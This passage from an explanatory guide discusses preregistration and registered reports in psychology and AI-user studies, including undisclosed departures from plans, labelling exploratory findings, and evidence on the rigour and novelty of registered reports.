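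Some of the studies they examined disclosed departures from the preregistered plan well. In one, the researchers excluded eight participants under a preregistered rule and four more under a rule they had not preregistered. They explained the departure and reported that including the four did not change any of the results.

*The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and also found frequent undisclosed departures, with no sign of improvement over time. The departures mostly involved data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. More comprehensive templates usually produced more usable plans. Readers can look for departures by comparing the paper with the registration, and *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for doing this.

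### Exploratory work and registered reports

Researchers who preregister can still explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory. This is the usual reply to those who worry that a fixed plan leads to dull or messy papers with no room for the unexpected, and that journals will be less willing to publish them. The finding that gave Recchia and colleagues' paper its title was exploratory, and they labeled it that way. They found that after researching an answer online, people became more confident in what the AI had told them, even when it was wrong.

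In van den Akker and colleagues' 2023 comparison, journals took about as long to review preregistered papers as other papers, and the preregistered ones received slightly more citations. The comparison included only published papers, so it can't show how many preregistered studies journals rejected.

The objection is stronger for early work, where the researcher doesn't yet know what to measure. A detailed plan for a first look at how people talk to a new chatbot would be mostly guesswork, and the researcher would depart from it almost immediately. The registry that Wiseman and Watt studied deals with this by requiring much less of studies that researchers submit as exploratory. A short record of the question and the planned sample would be enough.

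In a *registered report*, a stricter form of preregistration, the researcher submits the plan to a journal before collecting data, reviewers ask for changes, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This removes the incentive to find something significant. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a comparison in which 44% of registered reports had a positive result for their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

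Registered reports don't seem to be less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

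The main drawback is having to wait for reviewers before collecting data. If the study uses a live chatbot, the company that runs it might replace the model in the meantime. The running example uses saved answers, so its researcher could wait without that risk.
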